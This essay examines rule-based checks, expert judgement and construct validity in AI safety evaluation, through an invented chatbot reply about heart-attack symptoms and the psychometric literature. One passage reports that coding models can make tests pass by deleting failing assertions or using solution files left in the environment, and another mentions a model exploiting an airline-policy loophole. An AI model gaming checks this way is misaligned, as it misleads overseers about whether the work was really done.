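# Rule compliance and adequacy as a construct validity problem in AI safety evaluation

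## Rule checks, expert judgement and the difference between them

AI developers, government institutes and independent testers evaluate language models by giving them large numbers of prompts and scoring the answers. A safety evaluation might test whether a model refuses to help plan an attack, or whether it responds well to a person in danger. Few organisations can afford to have experts read every answer, so a program often scores them by checking each one against a rule written beforehand. Psychologists and educational testers use the concept of construct validity to examine whether a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure.

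To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father has felt a heavy pressure in his chest for the past half hour, is sweating, and has an aching left arm. She asks what it might be and whether an antacid would help. The chatbot's reply, about eight hundred words long, discusses indigestion, muscle strain and anxiety, gives advice on each, and recommends trying the antacid. The last sentence gives the emergency number to call if the symptoms persist.

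The developer's safety test contains the rule "mentions emergency services". A program searches the reply for the emergency number, finds it, and records a pass. A clinician who reads the same reply calls it inadequate because these are signs of a possible heart attack, the daughter needs to phone at once, and she may well stop reading at the antacid. Neither result is a mistake. The rule checks only whether the number is present, while the clinician judged whether the reply would get the man help in time.

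### Kinds of rule check

A rule check is an automated test of whether an output meets a stated rule. The simplest checks match text. Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example `key_phrase in output`, which is true if the phrase appears anywhere in the output. Exact matching is stricter and requires the whole output to equal a stored answer.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method) built from rules that a short program can verify. The rules include using a keyword, writing more than 400 words or using a set number of bullet points. IFEval excludes instructions like "write with a funny tone" because the standard for meeting them is unclear. Later benchmarks have extended the approach to a broader range of constraints, according to *Diagnosing and Correcting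 Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). In safety work, the usual example of text matching is a search for refusal phrases, such as "I can't help with that".

Other checks inspect the results of running code or taking actions. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code and compares its output with the expected output. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes how the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified applies this idea to real problem reports from open-source software. A model's fix passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the tests that already passed. The same approach works for agents, which are models that take actions through software tools. If an agent reports "Your flight has been booked", the check is whether the database contains a reservation.

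A classifier is a model that sorts outputs into categories, such as harmful and harmless, after training on examples that people have labelled. Its classifications depend on those people's judgements and on how closely a new output resembles the examples they labelled.

The most flexible kind of check uses an LLM judge, a language model that rates an output or decides whether it meets a requirement. The requirements usually come as a list called a rubric, and each one is a rubric item. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) gives the usual reason for using LLM judges, that code is well suited to checking definite outcomes, such as whether a file exists, but poorly suited to assessing the nuances of written reasoning. In the medical benchmark *LiveMedBench* (2026), software converts physicians' responses into separate rubric items, and a model marks each one as met or not met. One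 item might require the answer to name norovirus as the likely cause of an illness, and another might penalise an answer that suggests antibiotics for a viral infection.

How much judgement an item leaves to the checker depends on its wording. *CLR-voyance* (2026), which concerns decisions about hospital inpatients, gives its LLM judge the sample item "Provides clear emergency advice", which the judge must mark true or false. For the reply about the father, the verdict depends on how the judge interprets "clear". One judge could accept the number because it is plainly printed in the last line, and another could reject it because eight hundred words come before it. Under a sample rule in Anthropic's documentation, by contrast, an answer is incorrect unless it mentions a particular company in its first sentence. A similar medical rule, "gives the emergency number in the first sentence", would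 leave the judge almost nothing to interpret. It would have failed the chatbot's reply, but it would also fail a reply that began "This could be a heart attack" and gave the number in the second sentence.

A strict rule still involves judgement, but its author exercises it before seeing the answers, whereas an LLM judge exercises some of it while reading the answer.

### Adequacy, constructs, reliability and validity

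The clinician assessed adequacy, which is whether an output is good enough for its purpose in the particular case, as judged by people qualified in the field. For example, an emergency number in the last line might be adequate in a reply to someone with a mild cold. Qualified people can disagree, and they make mistakes, so their verdicts are evidence about adequacy and need scrutiny too.

A developer who reports how many replies passed the emergency rule generally wants to show something broader, such as that the chatbot handles emergencies safely. Measurement specialists call this broader quality a construct, meaning something that a score should reflect but that cannot be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which can be measured directly. Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, *Validating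 Claims About AI* (2025), makes the same distinction between "intelligence" and arithmetic accuracy. In the father's case, the presence of the number can be measured directly, but safe handling of an emergency is a construct, and the number is at best one sign of it.

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when the rater, run or occasion changes. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines validity as the degree to which accumulated evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of a score for a given use. Construct validity is the degree to which that evidence and theory support interpreting the score as a measure of the intended construct.

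*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI benchmarks. One of its examples is GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, and researchers treat the score as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning. The comparison is easy to make, but it cannot settle whether a model that gets these answers right is reasoning and would do as well on other problems that call for reasoning. Doubts about a benchmark are usually of this second kind, about what the score measures rather than how it is calculated.

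The emergency rule is perfectly reliable. An engineer who searches the chatbot's reply for the emergency number a thousand times will get a thousand passes, and a colleague on another computer will get the same result. The score is also valid if "pass" means only that the reply contains the number. But if "pass" means that the chatbot handled the emergency safely, all thousand scores are wrong, and rerunning the search will not expose the error. The clinician is probably less consistent, and when tired she might accept a borderline reply that she rejected the week before. The developer would still learn more about safe handling from her verdicts than from the search.

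LLM judges can have problems with both reliability and validity. The same judge may give different verdicts on the same text from one run to the next. Evaluators can reduce this inconsistency by running the judge several times or using several judges, but agreement among the verdicts doesn't prove that they are valid. For example, a judge that always counts a reply as "clear emergency advice" if it contains the number somewhere will pass the reply about the father every time.

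Evaluators also need to distinguish an inconsistent check from an inconsistent model. A chatbot may put the emergency number first in one reply and last in the next, even when the prompt is identical. Anthropic's guide to agent evaluations therefore recommends running several trials of each task. A pass rate that varies between trials may reflect changes in the model's replies, even if the check is consistent.

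### False passes and false fails

A check can pass or fail a reply, and a qualified reader can judge the same reply adequate or inadequate. The table shows the four combinations for the daughter's question, using a check that searches for the emergency number or the words "emergency services".

| | The clinician finds the reply adequate | The clinician finds the reply inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **The check passes the reply** | Correct pass. The first sentence tells the daughter to phone the emergency number now. | False pass. The number appears only at the end of a long text. |
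| **The check fails the reply** | False fail. The reply opens with "Get an ambulance right now" but contains neither the number nor the words "emergency services". | Correct fail. The reply recommends an antacid and rest, and never suggests calling for help. |

The plain names avoid a confusion between fields, because a false pass is called a "false positive" in educational testing and a "false negative" in software testing. NCME defines a false positive as a person who meets the standard on the test but does not truly meet it, which corresponds to a false pass. Software testers are looking for defects, so the industry glossary entry for *false negative result*, reproduced by the testing company imbus, describes a test result that misses a real defect.

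Errors of both kinds can arise at two points. One is the program's implementation of the rule, which may not match what the rule says. "Get an ambulance right now" clearly mentions emergency services, but a program whose search terms are too narrow will miss it. Zhou and colleagues met this problem with the instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model might comply but put the sentence in bold, and the formatting characters would make a simple text match fail. They therefore added a second, looser score, which counts the instruction as followed if the answer passes either as written or after removing the formatting, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The looser score accepts good answers that the strict one rejects, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it can also pass an answer that exceeds its word limit, because removing the first line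 may bring it under the limit.

For the reply about the father, the mismatch was instead between the rule and adequacy. The program applied the rule exactly, so better text matching would not change the result. The developer would need a different rule or a reader to judge the reply.

Anthropic gives several examples of false fails. One grader expected the value 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. An audit of another benchmark found that a task could ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. In a simulated airline-booking task, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.5, failed the evaluation as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, though Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. That verdict depends on whose purpose the output should serve. An airline might say that an agent which exploits gaps in its policy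 has done the job badly, in which case the fail was correct.

Coding tests can also produce false passes. A model can sometimes make a test suite succeed by removing the assertion that fails, or by finding a solution file left in the test environment. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists both among the problems that evaluators should expect. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

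### Why evaluators use rule checks

Despite these errors, evaluators don't have clinicians read everything, largely because of the cost. They would have to find clinicians, pay them, and give them time to read eight hundred words carefully, then repeat this whenever the developer changes the model. A text search costs almost nothing, and LLM judges cost more than a search but far less than a panel of doctors.

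Automated tests are fast enough for a developer to run one after every modification to a system. A test could therefore reveal that a modification has pushed the emergency number down the page before any real user sees it, provided that the test's rule detects the change. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement of draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that automated benchmarks may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

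Repeatability matters most for comparisons. If different groups of clinicians score the replies of a model and its successor, a change in the scores may come from the clinicians rather than the models. A fixed text rule removes that possibility. An LLM judge only reduces it, since its verdicts can vary and its owner may replace the underlying model.

A written rule also gives other people something to inspect. Anyone who reads "mentions emergency services" can see that it doesn't specify where the mention should come, and can object before the test has scored any replies. Other people can't examine a clinician's verdict of "inadequate" in this way unless she explains it. Writing rules down can also help a team think. Anthropic points out that two engineers may read the same specification and form different ideas about how a system should handle unusual cases, and that a set of tests settles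 the difference.

Because of these advantages, some advisers strongly favour automation. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends that readers "prioritize volume over quality", on the grounds that many questions with slightly weaker automated grading are better than a few graded by hand. That is reasonable when the grading errors vary in direction, because they tend to offset one another across a large test, but it is poor advice when the errors all run the same way. For example, if a chatbot habitually leaves the emergency number until last and the grader does not detect this, each additional question adds another false pass.

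The International Network also warns that evaluators who decide to automate may drift towards qualities that a machine can score easily and away from the ones they set out to study. A program can detect a phone number far more easily than it can tell whether a frightened reader would act on it. The Network therefore advises evaluators to treat automation as a deliberate design decision and to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. For the emergency rule, the sample would have to include replies that passed, because a clinician who reviewed only the failures would never see the reply that the daughter received.

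## Stating what a passing score is supposed to show

Before comparing a check with clinicians' verdicts, a developer has to write down what a pass is supposed to show. For the emergency rule, a pass could mean that the reply complies with the rule, which is true if it contains the number or the words "emergency services". It could also mean that the reply is adequate, which is true if it would get the father help in time. A search that finds the number or the words is close to proof of compliance but weak evidence of adequacy. A results table headed "Emergency safety: 96%" doesn't specify which is meant, and most readers will assume adequacy.

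In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) build a method for AI evaluation around this choice. They ask evaluators to decide whether a claim concerns something directly measurable or a construct, and whether the claim is about the same thing they measured. Their opening example is a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. That result gives reasonable support to the claim that the model can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much less to the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

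### When compliance is the goal

Sometimes a passing score only needs to show compliance. Suppose a law requires a lender's chatbot to display a prescribed sentence about interest charges before a customer applies for a loan. A search for that sentence measures exactly what the law demands, so evaluators don't need to infer any hidden quality from the result. Salaudeen and colleagues regard construct validity as trivially satisfied in such cases, perhaps because someone has already turned a vague concern into a definite requirement, as the legislature did here when it wrote the sentence. Similarly, if a user asks for fewer than 100 words, a word count is enough to check compliance.

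Evaluators still need to check that the test conversations cover every kind of loan the law applies to, and that the result holds where customers use the chatbot. For example, a search of the raw text might find the sentence even though the phone app cuts it off at the bottom of the screen.

The lender loses this protection as soon as it widens the claim. If the law requires a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure, somebody has to judge what is clear, so compliance itself depends on judgement. If the lender tells its regulator that customers understand what they will pay, it is making a claim about a construct, and the search alone can't support that claim.

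### A network of expected relations

Psychologists faced the harder kind of claim long before AI developers did. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. Its main innovation was construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl, who both took part, explained the reasoning behind it in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). An employer who wants a test to predict job performance can compare scores with later performance. If the test is a sample of the job, the behaviour it records may itself be what the employer cares about. Construct validation is needed when no available standard fully captures the quality being tested.

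Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the procedure with an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an experimenter tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1.) A researcher can report this correlation without explaining it, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety is open to rival explanations. For example, X might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might sweat over a failed exam.

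The researcher therefore collects more results and finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this whole pattern, and ambition doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl call such a system of expected relations a nomological network. Its laws, often only statistical, connect constructs with each other and with observable things. Researchers who claim that a test reflects a construct have to state enough of the network for others to accept or reject it, and they can't keep the claim if its predictions repeatedly fail.

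A developer who says that the emergency rule measures safe handling would have to commit itself to predictions of this kind:

- Pass rates are higher for chatbots that clinicians consider safe.
- Pass rates fall when an engineer instructs a chatbot to reassure users and play down their symptoms.
- Pass rates stay the same when an engineer adds the emergency number to a standard footer and changes nothing else.
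- Pass rates have little to do with the length of the replies.

The footer prediction fails because the search passes every reply that carries the footer. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar problem with coaching. If coaching improves pupils' test scores but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

They also show how to put rough limits on the problem. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation is irrelevant. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, a tentative lower bound for the relevant share is 36%. The true share then lies between 36% and 84%. For the emergency rule, a correlation of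 0.60 between pass rate and reply length would mean that at least 36% of the variation in pass rates had nothing to do with safe handling, provided that length is irrelevant to safe handling.

The outside standard deserves the same scrutiny. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because he straightened a blotter on the desk. A test that looks for rigidity in how patients copy a figure might be just as good a sample of the trait. They also point out that a measure can become better than the standard that first justified it. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of touch, but thermometers gave more regular results and physicists later explained why they worked. A rule check could in principle become a better measure than clinicians' verdicts, but it would need comparable evidence, such as results that correlate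 more closely than those verdicts do with whether patients reach hospital in time.

### Separating the quality from the method

A score can also depend on the measurement method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and argue that researchers can't separate the two by studying one trait with one method. They propose measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

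The invented matrix below covers 60 chatbots. A text search and a panel of clinicians each score the chatbots on two qualities, safe handling of emergencies and safe advice about medicines. The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how well each measure's scores agree when the measurement is repeated.

| | Emergencies, search | Medicines, search | Emergencies, clinicians | Medicines, clinicians |
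|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emergencies, search** | (0.98) | | | |
| **Medicines, search** | 0.70 | (0.97) | | |
| **Emergencies, clinicians** | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.80) | |
| **Medicines, clinicians** | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | (0.82) |

Campbell and Fiske first look at how well different methods agree when they measure the same quality. Here, those correlations are 0.30 for emergencies and 0.35 for medicines. They should be clearly above zero and large enough to justify further study. They should also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither quality nor method, which are 0.25 and 0.20, and they do by a small margin.

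The matrix fails the next requirement, which is that a measure should agree more closely with another method's measure of the same quality than with its own method's measure of a different quality. The emergency search correlates 0.30 with the clinicians' emergency ratings but 0.70 with the medicines search. Reply length could plausibly explain this, because a longer reply has more chances to contain a term from either list. Campbell and Fiske's final requirement is that the qualities relate to each other in the same pattern under every method. An evaluator needs at least three qualities to test this.

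The clinicians' ratings have the same weakness. Their ratings of the two qualities correlate at 0.45, possibly because a confident tone improves a chatbot's marks for both. Campbell and Fiske found effects like this throughout the psychological literature. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with courtesy scores from a word-association test.

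Campbell and Fiske define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. By these definitions, agreement among LLM judges that run on the same model is evidence of reliability, while agreement between an LLM judge and a clinician is evidence of validity.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the approach to 56 existing benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and ran 53 models on each. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept their developers said they measured and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. After they dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, capability benchmarks in the same group usually agreed, but safety benchmarks often didn't. Many correlations among the benchmarks for refusal, detection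 of unsafe content or bias were near or below zero.

The scoring method also mattered. Desai and colleagues took benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal and estimated how well sharing a concept and sharing a scoring format each predicted similar rankings. With three formats (multiple choice, exact matching of free answers, and LLM judging), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only LLM judging from everything else, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero. These figures need caution because existing benchmarks don't combine every concept with every format, as Campbell and Fiske's design requires. Desai and colleagues also don't treat weak agreement among safety benchmarks as proof that they are badly built. "Bias" or "refusal" may cover several things, and two sound benchmarks could each measure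 a different one.

Their clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text gives no way to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. The models' accuracy rankings on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks.

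### What a check leaves out and what it lets in

The psychologist Samuel Messick gave general names to these two kinds of failure. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores vary with something outside the construct. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) condenses a theory that Messick had published at length in 1989. In it, he warns that both threats are present in every assessment.

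The emergency rule has both problems. It doesn't check whether the reply tells the reader to phone immediately, whether the instruction comes early enough to be useful, or whether the rest of the text undermines it by recommending an antacid. It also gives credit for the footer, which raises the pass rate without making anyone safer. Messick calls this irrelevant easiness. In the opposite case, irrelevant difficulty, something beside the point lowers a score, as when a search for an American emergency number fails a good reply to a user in Britain. Using one procedure for every model doesn't remove these problems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines comparisons of how often attacks on AI models succeed, argues that an identical procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement.

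Evaluators can disagree about what is irrelevant. Messick's example is skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards describe. Similarly, clear writing might count as a distraction in a test of medical knowledge, but it is part of the construct in a test of emergency handling, because the daughter has to understand the reply before she can act on it. The developer has to settle such points when it defines the construct, since afterwards it will be tempted to call any awkward result irrelevant.

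Messick distinguishes six aspects of construct validity, which he treats as a single concept. Each aspect needs its own evidence, and an evaluator who lacks evidence on one must explain why the gap is acceptable. For the emergency rule, the six aspects raise the following questions.

| Aspect | Question about the emergency rule |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the prompts and the rule cover the important parts of safe handling, including strokes, overdoses and users who play down their symptoms? |
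| Substantive | Does the number appear in response to signs of danger, or at the end of every medical reply? |
| Structural | Does the scoring combine separate results in the way that the parts of safe handling combine? |
| Generalizability | Does the pass rate hold for other wordings, languages and runs? |
| External | Do pass rates rise with clinicians' ratings and stay unrelated to things like length? |
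| Consequential | What happens to patients and ambulance services when developers choose chatbots by this score, and does any harm come from a flaw in the score? |

### Adding items up or requiring them together

The structural question matters most for rubrics, where a developer has to combine many results into one score. Additive scoring counts the items an answer meets. Suppose a developer replaces the emergency rule with ten equally weighted items and receives two new answers to the daughter's question.

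| Rubric item | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tells the daughter to phone for an ambulance now | Not met | Met |
| 2. Names a heart attack as a possible cause | Met | Met |
| 3. Advises the father to sit down and rest | Met | Met |
| 4. Uses plain language | Met | Met |
| 5. States that a chatbot cannot make a diagnosis | Met | Met |
| 6. Explains other causes of chest pain | Met | Not met |
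| 7. Asks about existing heart disease | Met | Not met |
| 8. Asks about current medicines | Met | Not met |
| 9. Explains what antacids do | Met | Not met |
| 10. Acknowledges the daughter's worry | Met | Not met |
| **Additive score** | **0.9** | **0.5** |

Answer A is more thorough but suggests seeing a doctor if the pain continues. Answer B is four sentences long and tells her to phone now. The clinician prefers B without hesitation, because nothing else in A makes up for the missing referral. Yet A gets a higher additive score, even if all twenty marks are correct. A developer that trained a model on this total would encourage more answers like A.

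Giving the referral more weight can put B ahead of A. If the referral has weight *w* and every other item has weight 1, A scores 9/(9 + *w*) and B scores (4 + *w*)/(9 + *w*), so B scores higher once *w* is greater than 5. At a weight of 6, A scores 0.60 and B scores 0.67, but an answer with the referral and only two other items scores 0.53, still below A. Every answer with the referral outscores every answer without it only when *w* is greater than 9. At a weight of 10, any answer with the referral scores at least 10/19, or 0.53, and any answer without it scores at most 9/19, or 0.47. A pass mark of 0.5 then has exactly the same effect as a rule that no answer can pass without the referral.

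Conjunctive scoring makes that requirement explicit by giving credit for a group of items only when an answer meets all of them. If the group contains all ten items, A and B both fail, and the score no longer distinguishes a dangerous answer from a merely brief one. Suppose instead that the clinician names the first three items as essential. B meets all three and A doesn't. If the developer treats those three items as a block worth three points and still adds the remaining seven, A outscores B by 0.7 to 0.5, because points from the other items make up for the lost block. To match the clinician's preference, the developer has to make the essential group a condition of passing and use the other items only to rank the answers that pass.

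Conjunctive scoring is also more sensitive to checker errors. If an LLM judge wrongly marks a met item as missing 5% of the time, with independent errors, a perfect answer would still average 0.95 under additive scoring. Under conjunctive scoring, it would pass a three-item condition about 86% of the time and a ten-item condition only about 60%. A developer therefore has good reason to keep the essential group small and to check those items most carefully.

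Additive scoring is appropriate where strengths can offset weaknesses. For example, a reply that explains other causes of chest pain poorly but asks good questions about medicines may be about as useful as one that explains the causes well but asks poor questions. Messick raised the same issue about a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. A total score lets skill in one part of algebra compensate for weakness in another, and he asked whether setting a minimum for each prerequisite skill would place students better.

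### From a score to a decision in four steps

The algebra test came from a 1992 article by the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who used it to show how testers can validate a score by stating the argument for its use. Messick found this approach helpful but warned that such an argument may be incomplete, and he thought Kane's was incomplete about the total score. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) asks testers to lay out every inference between a performance and the decision based on it, and then to look for the weakest one. These inferences are typically scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision.

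Suppose the developer sends its chatbot 200 emergency prompts, five times each, and 960 of the 1,000 replies pass the search. The developer wants to release the chatbot without having clinicians review its answers. Scoring is the inference from a reply to a pass or fail, and it holds fairly well. The search finds the emergency number wherever it appears, although it misses replies that say "get an ambulance".

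Generalization is the inference from these 1,000 replies to the replies the chatbot would give to similar users. If all 200 prompts describe chest pain in fluent English, the result is weak evidence of how the chatbot handles strokes or hurried messages full of spelling mistakes. The developer can fix this with a broader set of prompts, and will then have a sound estimate that the chatbot gives the emergency number about 96% of the time.

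Extrapolation is the inference from that estimate to safe handling of emergencies, and the argument fails at this step. The reply about the father contained the number but would probably have delayed his treatment. Testing another 10,000 prompts would only make the estimate more precise. The developer instead needs qualified people to judge the replies that passed.

The decision to release relies on the faulty extrapolation, but it would need separate support even if the extrapolation were sound. Someone has to decide how many inadequate replies are tolerable and estimate what users would do without the chatbot. Kane holds that validating an interpretation doesn't validate a use that relies on it, that bad consequences can make a use unacceptable, and that rejecting a use needn't discredit the interpretation. The 96% is still a good estimate of how often the number appears, and the developer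 can still use the search to notice when an update removes it.

### Where the theorists disagree

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. They accept that correlations, networks and arguments may help researchers find out whether a test is valid, but reject them as part of the definition of validity.

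The causal condition exposes a weakness that correlations can hide. Careful developers might employ clinicians to improve their chatbots and also, as house style, put the emergency number in a footer, while careless developers do neither. Pass rates on the emergency rule would then correlate strongly with safe handling across the market. But safe handling wouldn't cause the passes, and a careless developer could easily copy the footer. An evaluator can test for causation by editing replies. Moving the instruction to phone from the last line to the first makes the reply about the father much better but doesn't change the search result. Deleting the number from a good reply that still says "get an ambulance" changes the result, though the reply remains adequate.

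The condition that the attribute must exist is harder to apply. "Safe handling of emergencies" might be a single disposition that varies between chatbots. It might equally be a label for separate habits that don't vary together, such as spotting strokes, asking about overdoses and giving instructions early. In that case no single attribute causes the scores, and a strict follower of Borsboom and colleagues would want a separate test for each habit. Cronbach and Meehl are more lenient, since they allow a construct to begin as a loose summary of related observations that researchers revise as results come in.

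The theorists also disagree about what has validity. Borsboom and colleagues say the test does. Messick says validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, and Cronbach and Meehl wrote that researchers validate a principle for making inferences. The American professional bodies also take this interpretive view. Their joint Standards, quoted in Shepard's *Evaluating test validity* (2016), tie validity to interpretations of scores "for proposed uses of tests", as does the NCME glossary. The interpretive view is more convenient for a rule check, because the same search can be valid evidence that a number is present without being valid evidence that a patient is safe. A supporter of the causal view can make the same point by calling the search a valid test of one attribute and an invalid test of another.

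The dispute over consequences makes more practical difference. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh separate the question of what validity means from the ethical question of when and how people should use test scores. Messick includes consequences within validity, but he counts harm against a score's validity only when a defect in the score causes it, a condition his critics can easily overlook. Suppose a health service picks a chatbot by its score, and the ambulance line is soon overloaded. If the extra callers are having heart attacks they would once have ignored, the score worked as intended, and Messick would call the overload a problem of social policy. If they have mild colds, and the chatbot won because the rule passes any reply that mentions emergency services, Messick would count the overload against the score's validity. Kane would let the health service reject this use of the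 score in either case. Borsboom and colleagues would agree that the second score is faulty, but because of what produces it, whether or not anyone had suffered.

### How AI researchers have taken up the theory

Salaudeen and colleagues side with theorists who don't want to treat every question as one of construct validity. They advise matching the evidence to the claim. Their example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer might use its model's accuracy on GPQA to claim that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those subjects, that it can answer specialised scientific questions generally, or that it has general reasoning ability that carries over to new fields.

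The claim about multiple-choice questions needs evidence that GPQA covers the three subjects well and that the result holds for other question sets. Experts wrote the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which supports the claim, though some subfields may be missing. The claim about reasoning needs much more evidence. The developer would have to show that scores agree with other measures of reasoning and don't merely reflect something else, such as memorised facts. The developer would also have to explain how reasoning relates to other abilities, and Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet produced an explicit nomological network for AI systems.

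They also describe a middle case that fits many rule checks. An evaluator may measure one observable thing to predict another, without settling what construct connects them. If the emergency search reliably predicted whether users phoned for help, a developer could use it even while clinicians still disagreed about how to define safe handling. The developer would need data on what users did, because agreement between the search and the chatbot's other test scores would not establish that prediction.

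The position paper *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) focuses on the work done before testing. It distinguishes the broad concept, its explicit definition, the instrument used to measure it, and the resulting measurements. The team behind the emergency rule went straight from a broad concern with emergencies to a text search. If the team had written a definition first, a clinician could have objected that it didn't specify when the reader should phone.

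Bean and colleagues' review of AI benchmarks suggests that such gaps are common. They began with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, narrowed them by keyword and with a language model's help, and had 29 experts examine the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure. Among the definitions, the reviewers considered 47.8% contested, which means that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. Benchmarks of alignment often fell into this group because they target qualities such as "harmlessness". (A separate review covers 210 benchmarks specific to safety.)

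The scoring methods were mostly simple. Exact matching was used in 81.3% of the benchmarks and was the only method in 40.7%. LLM judges appeared in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The benchmarks that use exact matching depend on an argument that a matched answer reflects something more general. Their prevalence doesn't show that most benchmarks are invalid, since exact matching is a good way to score arithmetic, for example.

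Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence for that argument, and Bean and colleagues counted even a suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. About a third of the papers compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject, which is the least that Campbell and Fiske would ask. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and when two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

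Bean and colleagues' first of eight recommendations is that benchmark developers define precisely what they intend to measure. They advise developers to state what the definition excludes and to measure its components separately. They also recommend testing whether formatting demands affect scores, sampling tasks deliberately, and checking whether failures reflect the intended quality or something else. The reviewers classed 61.2% of the benchmarks' target qualities as composites of several abilities, so many benchmarks besides medical rubrics also raise the question of how to combine results.

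Cronbach and Meehl noted that if one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes suppressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works may convince the first that it doesn't. A developer that reports on "harmlessness" or "emergency safety" has the same problem, because its readers may define those terms differently. It can reduce the problem by making a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "When an adult describes symptoms of a heart attack or stroke, a pass means that an emergency physician would expect the reply to make the reader phone for help at once." This claim specifies the users, the situations and the people whose judgement counts, so a physician who reads the reply about the father can say whether the pass was correct.

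## Obtaining expert judgements to compare against

To test the claim that a pass means an emergency physician would expect the reader to phone at once, the developer has to ask emergency physicians. Their verdicts form the reference standard, the expert judgements against which the developer compares the check's results. The number of false passes the developer finds will depend on which physicians it chooses, how it words the question and how it handles disagreement among them.

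### Choosing the experts and the question

The experts' knowledge has to match the claim. An emergency physician knows which symptoms require an ambulance, but someone who answers emergency calls may better predict what a frightened daughter will do after reading eight hundred words. A claim about both the symptoms and her reaction may need both kinds of expert.

Experts can also have long experience in a field without being trained to use a particular rating scale. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) asked 15 counselling experts to rate simulated sessions in which one AI model played the counsellor and another played the client. Eleven of the experts had at least ten years' experience, but the researchers did not train them to interpret the scales consistently. In earlier studies, formal training on the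 parent version of those scales took about 40 hours. Kiuchi and colleagues therefore treat the panel's average as a professional standard for comparison that contains its own errors.

The wording of the question determines what the developer can learn from the experts' verdicts. If the developer asks clinicians whether a reply mentions emergency services, the clinicians repeat the program's check by hand, and their answers can only reveal faults in the program. To learn about adequacy, the developer has to ask something like "Is this reply good enough for this user?" The answer is a holistic rating, a single overall judgement made without adding up rubric items.

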